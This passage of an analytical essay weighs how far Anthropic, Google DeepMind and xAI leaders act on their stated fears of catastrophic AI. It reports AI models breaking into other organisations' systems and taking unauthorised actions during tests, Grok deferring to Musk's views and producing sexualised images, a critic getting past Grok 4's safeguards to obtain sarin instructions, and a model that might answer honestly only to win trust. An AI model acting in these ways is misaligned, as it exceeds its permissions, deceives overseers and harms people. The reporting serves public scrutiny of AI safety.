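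Anthropic kept this promise quickly. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

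Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and not all of them are as free to publish as METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

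In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding supports Amodei's alarm, and METR published it within weeks of moving in. But a company about to sell shares would have little reason to suppress it, since an investor could read it as excellent news. It would be a better test of the arrangement if METR found and reported that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment.

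Admitting METR's staff does not bind Anthropic, because they cannot stop a training run or a release. They can, however, make it much harder to mislead the people who do have that power, a protection OpenAI's former directors say they lacked. The most powerful check Amodei favours is government authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that presents significant risks. Anthropic's published policy proposals include this authority, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes, but Amodei cannot create it by himself, and it will not limit any company until a legislature acts.

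### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Keeping that promise could have cost the company a great deal. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

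The company argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind. How much such a pause would achieve depends on how far ahead the developer is.

If Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for three, the dangerous capability arrives three months later and Anthropic is still ahead. If the two are level, the same pause doesn't delay the capability at all, and Anthropic may lose customers for good. Controlplane Labs, a critical blog, complained that the new condition "conveniently eliminates the scenario where pausing would cost market position or government contracts". This is true, but Anthropic also has its best argument for not pausing in that scenario.

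That argument works much better for some dangers than for others. A pause by Anthropic would do little to stop a terrorist from using a chatbot to make a weapon, because he could use a rival's. But it would remove whatever risk Anthropic's own models add of a model escaping during training or testing. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through such an escape. If one stops, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 9.8% to 5%, provided that the other does not become more reckless. Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so it has to count its own models as a source of this risk.

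Two sincere believers who agreed entirely about how dangerous AI is could have made different choices. One who expected pressure from rivals and investors might keep the promise because it limited his choices. The other might believe that his rivals were careless and only weeks behind, and drop the promise because he thought a lone pause would take the most careful company out of the race. A leader who cared only about market share would also drop it and give the same reasons as the second believer. So the change reveals little about what Amodei believes and more about how much a voluntary promise is worth, since Anthropic could withdraw this one by publishing a new version of its own policy.

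The timing makes the change look worse, because a commitment to pause is most useful when it is about to become inconvenient. Anthropic dropped this one in the same month that it admitted how subjective its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 had become. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but it said the change was unrelated to those negotiations, and there is no evidence otherwise.

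Defenders of version 3.0 reply that voluntary policies were never meant to be unbreakable. They were meant to try out practices that legislators could later make compulsory, and the new version still does this through published risk reports and outside review. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now cite as their excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals Rather Than Delay Risky AI* reports his argument that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His complaint fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, given Amodei's opposition to the ban on state laws. Still, Anthropic would have had no competitive reason to abandon its original promise if the same rule had applied to every company.

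### What restraint has cost

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A month earlier Amodei had called domestic mass surveillance a bright red line, so his conduct matched his words when giving way would have been much easier. The refusal had some commercial benefit, since Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, according to Atlas Daily, but he could hardly have counted on that. The episode is good evidence of integrity, but it is weaker evidence of whether he would hold back a dangerous model, because the dispute was about how a customer could use one.

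Better evidence on that question comes from Anthropic's handling of Mythos, one of its most capable models. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic made a larger sacrifice than OpenAI did with its two-week pause in August. But by Amodei's account Anthropic was several months ahead, so the delay does not show what the company would do if a rival had caught up.

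Anthropic also bears a smaller, daily cost for running classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make biological weapons. In some models, they account for nearly 5% of the cost of serving customers. Amodei wrote in January that some competitors had adopted similar protections and others had not, and that no company was required to keep them.

Anthropic's summer pauses, like OpenAI's, are limited evidence that a belief in catastrophic risk makes a company more cautious. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work and required each team to meet certain criteria before returning to its former job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*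 (2026). These steps came after its models had acted without authorisation, and a company with no fear of catastrophe might have done the same to protect its reputation. Halting the evaluations prevented some accidents, but it also meant that Anthropic learned less about what the models could do.

By Amodei's account, the delay he announced on 30 November had no such trigger. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, and he said it would wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so outsiders could not confirm that it had moved. But it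 also found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and it accepted that something had been postponed.

Amodei also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it almost left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical capability level. A 14-day wait would then add at most 84 days in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. In September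 Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which the law he recommends might roughly achieve but Anthropic's own rule would not. Even these figures overstate the delay, because older models can keep helping with research during the wait.

Amodei has some excuse, since a company that waited 90 days alone might be overtaken. This is also the reasoning behind version 3.0, and in both cases it leads Anthropic to accept on its own only the part of a restriction that it can easily bear.

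Anthropic also continued to release frontier models. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It then delayed the general release of some newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair.

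The listing may make the costly choices harder, because Anthropic now has the kind of stock-market investors Altman wanted to avoid in 2023. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Its shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the news, though they clearly did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

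### Coxon's charge

Some criticism of Anthropic has come from its own staff. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The same month, Amodei conceded that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

Jacob Coxon, another researcher, went further when he resigned in September, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so leaving probably cost him money. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Anthropic was the most responsible of the companies building the technology.

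The reply is probably sincere, and the claim about Anthropic may well be true. By the standard applied to OpenAI, Anthropic has the better record in several respects. It held back a strong model for months, refused a powerful customer, and let outside evaluators in soon after promising to. But Coxon objected to the size of the gamble, and being more careful than competitors doesn't answer that, because the most careful company can still endanger the public.

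Amodei gave a fuller answer in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the builders' choices change the odds. He argued that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by example. When recruits choose the company for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down, and he says those firms almost always become more interested in the practice. He also granted that being ahead "accelerates the field". Whether the good influence outweighs the acceleration depends on how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Thezvi thinks the trade-off is bad, because Anthropic draws other companies into a faster race while setting an example of safety that he considers far too low.

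In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The decision to stop altogether would therefore depend on people who have spent years, and staked their fortunes, on the opposite view changing their minds. METR's evaluators could publish evidence that ought to change their minds, but they could not make the decision, and the trustees could force it only through the board.

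## Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind

Altman and Amodei run independent companies, but Demis Hassabis has answered to a parent company since 2014. That year Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory he co-founded in 2010, for a reported $650 million. He remained its chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he gave up daily control. A leader in his position may sincerely believe in catastrophic risk and still lack final authority over a dangerous model.

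### Would he slow down?

Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and has often discussed the subject since. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep the technology safe. A year later, at a summit in India, he warned that people may use beneficial systems for harm and that increasingly independent systems may do things their designers did not intend, according to Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*.

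In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that developers would need robust safeguards to keep control of self-improving systems. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems if they gave themselves enough time, but he thought they were not doing so. This criticism applies to his own laboratory. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) quotes one of its engineers, who described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race".

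At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get AI right. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He had long hoped that the world's best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together, in an institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the newsletter of the journalist Robert Wright, who replied that such conditional support is easy to express because nobody expects all the other developers to agree soon.

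Transformer called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis's answer, if he meant it, describes a more hopeful one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other stops, so an agreement needs penalties to hold. A leader who would rather pause if everyone else does is in an assurance game. He races only because he expects the others to, and inspectors who could verify that they had stopped might be enough to make him stop too. But an insincere leader would have given the same answer at Davos, and nobody could tell the two apart until a real agreement was on offer.

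Hassabis's view did not change when Google lost its lead. Google's Gemini 3 model had recently outperformed all its rivals when he spoke at Davos, but by August the company had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In September he still supported Amodei's call to slow down, which he said "points towards the right path forward", as The New Indian Express reported. A possible commercial motive is weak evidence that he is insincere, because one could be found whether Google was ahead and wanted to keep its lead or behind and wanted time to catch up.

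### A regulator paid for by the industry

Hassabis's July essay proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis called current AI-driven hacking risks "warning shots" and said he wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

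Amodei, by contrast, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, as Axios noted. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would pay for most of the body that judges them and help design its first tests, which could make it reluctant to fail their models. The plan offered some protection against this, since independent members would hold a majority on the board and the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers. Industry money would also let it hire experts and buy computing power that a government agency might struggle to afford.

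The proposed tests would probably not have prevented the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later that month, because those happened during testing and the body would examine models shortly before release. A developer could also use an unreleased model to build the next one without submitting it for testing. But compulsory tests would bind Google and its competitors, and would still bind Google after a change of leadership.

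### The attempts at independence

Hassabis tried to limit Google's control of DeepMind long before he asked a government for limits on AI laboratories. When he and his co-founders sold the company to Google, they obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board to oversee their technology and would not use it for military purposes. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015. Elon Musk took part, and he distrusted DeepMind enough to help found OpenAI that year.

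The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like that of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. They had little bargaining power because DeepMind depended on Google for money and computers, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI team to help the company compete better and release products faster, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT gets the headlines*.

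Hassabis's request for an ethics board is better evidence of his beliefs than most of his later statements. He made it years before warnings about catastrophic AI risk became common among chief executives, and a board with real power could have overruled him as well as Google. The later negotiations over independence are harder to interpret, because most founders would like the added freedom whatever they think of AI.

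Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, that by working closely with Google and understanding the pressures on a corporation, he would have a seat at the table and could speak up for safety when it mattered. In Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, Mallaby called this "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world".

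Hassabis had some reason to rely on people more than on formal structures. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman but failed to keep him out, and Google's ethics board had achieved very little. A respected colleague may stop a bad decision with one conversation, but outsiders cannot check what was said. If Google does something dangerous, they can't tell whether Hassabis objected and was overruled, agreed, or never heard about it beforehand. Google can also stop listening to him at any time.

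### His decisions and Google's

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after an outcry over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the public explanation for the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

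The change does not contradict Hassabis's warnings, because a person can fear losing control of AI and also want democracies to have it for their defence. But the change undid much of what he had asked for in 2014. Either he had changed his mind or his influence had not been enough to prevent the change. His signature makes a change of mind more likely, though executives do sign statements they argued against.

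The Pentagon contract of April 2026 looks more like Google's decision than Hassabis's. It allows the military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, xAI and others signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. Nolan reports that more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter to Pichai opposing the deal. They evidently thought that Pichai, not Hassabis, could reverse it. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of arguing internally, including an attempt to win over Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner and his colleagues had the same kind of influence that Hassabis relied on, though less of it, and it did not work for them.

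Hassabis bears more direct responsibility for the late safety documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because his laboratory built the model. Google released it to the public on 25 March 2025, calling that version experimental. About three weeks later, Google published a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, but critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

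No evidence has emerged that this delay harmed anyone. But publishing a document on time is far easier than holding back a model, and a company that publishes late gives outsiders less reason to expect it to hold back a model. Hassabis accepts that model cards matter, since his July 2026 essay included publishing them among the practices that leading developers should "be encouraged to adopt".

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised it for June and had still not released it in early August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company was late because it had failed to make coding a priority, and one of them said it had been preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson said that the model was in testing and acknowledged that coding needed improvement. Because a mistake can also delay a release, as it did here, delays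 alone do not show that Google is exercising the restraint Hassabis recommends.

In January Hassabis had told Semafor (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that it "may be a good thing" if AI advanced less quickly. He was talking about the whole field, which shortages of memory chips were slowing. A delay at Google alone did not slow the field, and Google worked hard to end that delay.

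### The handover

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was close and that he had decided to hand over his day-to-day responsibilities. He wanted to be free to think about longer-term questions and to influence what happens next, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over operations, including the development of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

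Pichai wrote in a memo that the new role would let Hassabis "put his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI" (quoted in ITPro, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*). DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

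The new post may suit Hassabis. *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's biography, describes a tension between his interest in pure science and his wish to play a pivotal part in humanity's encounter with another intelligence. As chief scientist he has more time for research, and he can still advise Pichai and lobby governments. But his influence over any particular model now depends on persuading people who do not report to him.

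Hassabis may have lost much of his control earlier. Kavukcuoglu began reporting directly to Pichai in June 2025, when he also became Google's chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Peers writes in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. If these accounts are right, people who trusted Google's models because Hassabis feared catastrophe were for some time relying on someone who no longer managed the work.

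Google, unlike OpenAI's board, could change the leadership of its laboratory with a few memos. That is an advantage only if those who can replace a leader would do so for safety. Google made this change after missed deadlines and the loss of prominent researchers, and Nolan's reporting ties it to competition, not to a dispute about risk. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai do not have the freedom that Jeff Dean, who left Google the same day as the change to co-found a company, described to the New York Times. He said that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

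### What his successors believe

Kavukcuoglu does not dismiss the danger. In a November interview with the Financial Times, he said that Google's models increasingly help to build their successors, and that people would continue to oversee the process because of concerns about losing control. In July Hassabis had named self-improving systems as a danger that would require strong safeguards. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with Google's recent progress, and Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* quotes him as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero". One interview about a company's recovery is weak evidence of how he would act on a bad test result, and outsiders have far less to judge him by than they had with Hassabis.

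On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, Pichai said the underlying risk of AI destroying humanity was fairly high, but he was optimistic because he thought that the higher the risk rose, the more people would unite to reduce it. This may be true of dangers that give plenty of warning. But Pichai is one of the few people who could slow AI development, and if they all wait for humanity to unite, the response he expects may come too late.

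Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, shared Hassabis's worry about extinction. She also signed the 2023 statement, and in August 2026 she said the risk was "not zero", according to Basir's *Can AI cause human extinction?* (2026). Colleagues like her can keep a laboratory careful after its leader leaves, but how much they achieve depends on whether the new leader listens to them.

Kavukcuoglu inherited Hassabis's staff, test procedures and written policies, but not the reasons people had for trusting Hassabis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer is 90% sure that a laboratory's present head would give up a major lead for safety, and 30% sure that an unknown successor would. If the head has a 15% chance of leaving each year, he has about a 44% chance of still being there in five years. The observer should then be about 57% sure that whoever has the job in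 five years would give up the lead. Even if AGI arrives within a few years, as Hassabis expects, a future head may be the one who decides what to do with it.

Because Google DeepMind's safety framework does not name who makes such decisions, outsiders can't even tell whether the final say changed hands in August.

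## Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both have more control over their companies than Hassabis had over Google DeepMind. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and runs SpaceX, the rocket company that bought it early in 2026. Zuckerberg holds special shares that carry most of the votes at Meta, so its board could not remove him against his will. Musk has called AI a threat to humanity's existence since 2014, while Zuckerberg has hardly discussed catastrophe in public. If a leader's stated belief largely determined how careful his company was, xAI would be far more careful than Meta.

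### Why Musk joined the race

In October 2024 Musk told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad. He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). His warnings long predate the company. In 2015 he joined AI researchers in calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as NDTV notes, and he later called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". In April 2026 he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026).

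In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month, according to Nevada company records, and he announced it publicly in July. The pause would have delayed OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, while xAI, which had no model yet, could have spent the six months hiring staff and buying chips. Musk may still have meant what he signed, since someone who expected the laboratories to ignore the letter might reasonably prepare for that. But his signature is weak evidence that he did, because he had nothing to pause.

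In June 2025, Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the *Terminator* films real, but then realised that it was happening whether he took part or not. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, and he preferred to participate. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, includes the remark. It also quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

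Musk's reason for building AI is weaker than Amodei's. Amodei argues that Anthropic's choices change the odds of disaster, so he has to show that they lower those odds. Musk said only that the technology was coming anyway, and a leader who thinks his choices make no difference has little reason to make sacrifices for safety.

By August 2026 Musk had a different argument. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and at his first meeting with its staff he said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, drew on a report by The Information and objected that if nobody will be able to control the technology, it hardly matters who builds it first.

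Who builds the system could matter if the builder can still shape its aims before losing control of it. Musk has argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. If he is right and his rivals would give their systems worse aims, he has a reason to hurry. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a detailed outside review, objects that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably curious, and that a curious AI might take over to pursue its curiosity. Musk's plan would therefore depend entirely on an idea that people could properly test only after it was too late to correct a mistake.

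His case also shows why a stated probability of disaster is a poor guide to what a leader will do. Suppose two leaders both put the risk at 15%. One believes that six more months of safety work would reduce it to 10%, the other only to 14.9%. If both also think that the delay would add one percentage point of risk by letting a careless rival get ahead, only the first should wait. Their decisions differ because they disagree about how much precautions would achieve, and Musk's remarks to the Cursor staff suggest that he expects little from efforts to keep control.

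In September 2026 Musk nevertheless wrote "Dario is right" when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman also endorsed Amodei's essay and promised to admit outside evaluators, but Musk made no commitment. It is unclear whether a slowdown would serve Musk's commercial interests. In November he reportedly renamed a chat group of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). If SpaceX is behind its competitors, a slowdown would give it time to catch up. But SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which might want less of it if they slowed down.

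### Safety at xAI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their models. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the company missed that deadline and that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk.

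xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that Google and OpenAI had published such reports late, whereas xAI appeared to have skipped the step. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But Hendrycks gave no results, so outsiders had no way of telling whether the tests were any good.

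An earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler that month and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. The company promptly changed Grok's instructions and published the new ones, but only after the public had found the fault.

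The finished framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August along with a model card for Grok 4. It named loss of control as one of two main dangers, as one would expect given Musk's years of warnings about it. But its test for that danger was very weak. xAI would consider a model safe to release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a set of questions that pressure a model to lie. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if its answer differs from the one it gives without the role.

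AI Lab Watch objected that a limit of 50% was far too high and that the test measured the wrong thing. A model that says what its instructions push it to say is a nuisance, but the danger Musk describes comes from a model with aims of its own. Such a model could answer honestly in a test so that people would trust it.

In Grok 4's model card, xAI acknowledged that the model had strong abilities in biology and chemistry and said that it relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models might. xAI included this finding in the card at first but removed it within two days without announcing the change. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. AI Lab Watch also reported that the model still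 answered a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI had published the card, though it later refused.

This harsh review comes from a single critic, who also considers this kind of misuse a smaller danger than a model with hidden aims. But xAI itself said that Grok 4's safety depended on its safeguards, and the critic got past them simply by asking.

Later versions of the framework followed new laws. xAI (2025) said that its December revision complied with California's act on frontier AI, and the version in force from 30 June 2026 takes much of its terminology from a European Union code of practice. That version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of xAI (2026), is more serious. It requires a full assessment of the company's frontier models at least once a year and a finding of acceptable risk before any of them is released, but it does not specify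 who makes that finding.

The framework also calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative", and describes a superintelligence that "hypothetically might" escape. Less than two months later, Musk told Cursor's staff that loss of control was inevitable. Perhaps lawyers toned down the document, or perhaps the people who wrote it don't share his view. Either way, xAI's employees follow its procedures when they test a model, so Musk's belief protects nobody unless he puts it into them.

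In January 2026 regulators began to investigate sexualised images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, had been asking it to undress people in pictures. Grok generated more than a million sexualised images, including some that involved minors, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). Former employees complained that xAI had weakened its safety measures, reportedly with Musk's encouragement. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

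The same month, Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "we need to be very careful with AI". Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

The scandal is weak evidence of how much Musk fears AI. Sexualised images gravely harm the people in them, but they are not a catastrophe in the sense used here, and he may fear extinction while regarding most limits on a chatbot as censorship. The scandal reveals more about his company, which could have foreseen this misuse and had the means to block it, since it did so within days of a regulator's intervention. If a model is dangerous, xAI may not have time to correct a mistake after release.

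### The fight over control of OpenAI

In 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit funded largely by Musk, its founders discussed setting up a company that could raise more money. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Musk wanted to control this company at first, though he expected his control to shrink as its board grew. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, wrote to him in September 2017 that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They acknowledged that he had told them he did not want such control, but said the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. He broke off the talks and left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and released them while Musk was suing it.

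A strong belief in catastrophic risk can lead a person to seek final authority or to insist that nobody hold it. Musk's bid for control is consistent with sincere fear, since someone who is terrified of AI and trusts his own judgement more than anyone else's would naturally want the final say. The more frightened he is, the harder he may find it to leave the decision to other people. Sutskever and Brockman also took the danger seriously, and it made them unwilling to let one person have that power.

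Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk had accepted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it, and implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

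Savitt also asked why Musk had not founded another non-profit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole ..." Musk answered (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). That grievance does not explain why he set up xAI to make a profit if he believed profit made AI dangerous.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described, and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She told both sides to keep the danger to humanity out of the trial. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk tried and failed to keep out xAI's safety record.

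In May the jury took less than two hours to reject his claims, and the judge accepted its verdict. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* (2026) explains that he sued too late, because the law allowed him three years for one claim and two for the other. Savitt called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, but it didn't decide whether he sued out of concern for humanity either. He had asked the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's restructuring, which would have suited both a worried founder and a competitor.

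### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one to use for their own goals. He said that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", but he did not mention extinction.

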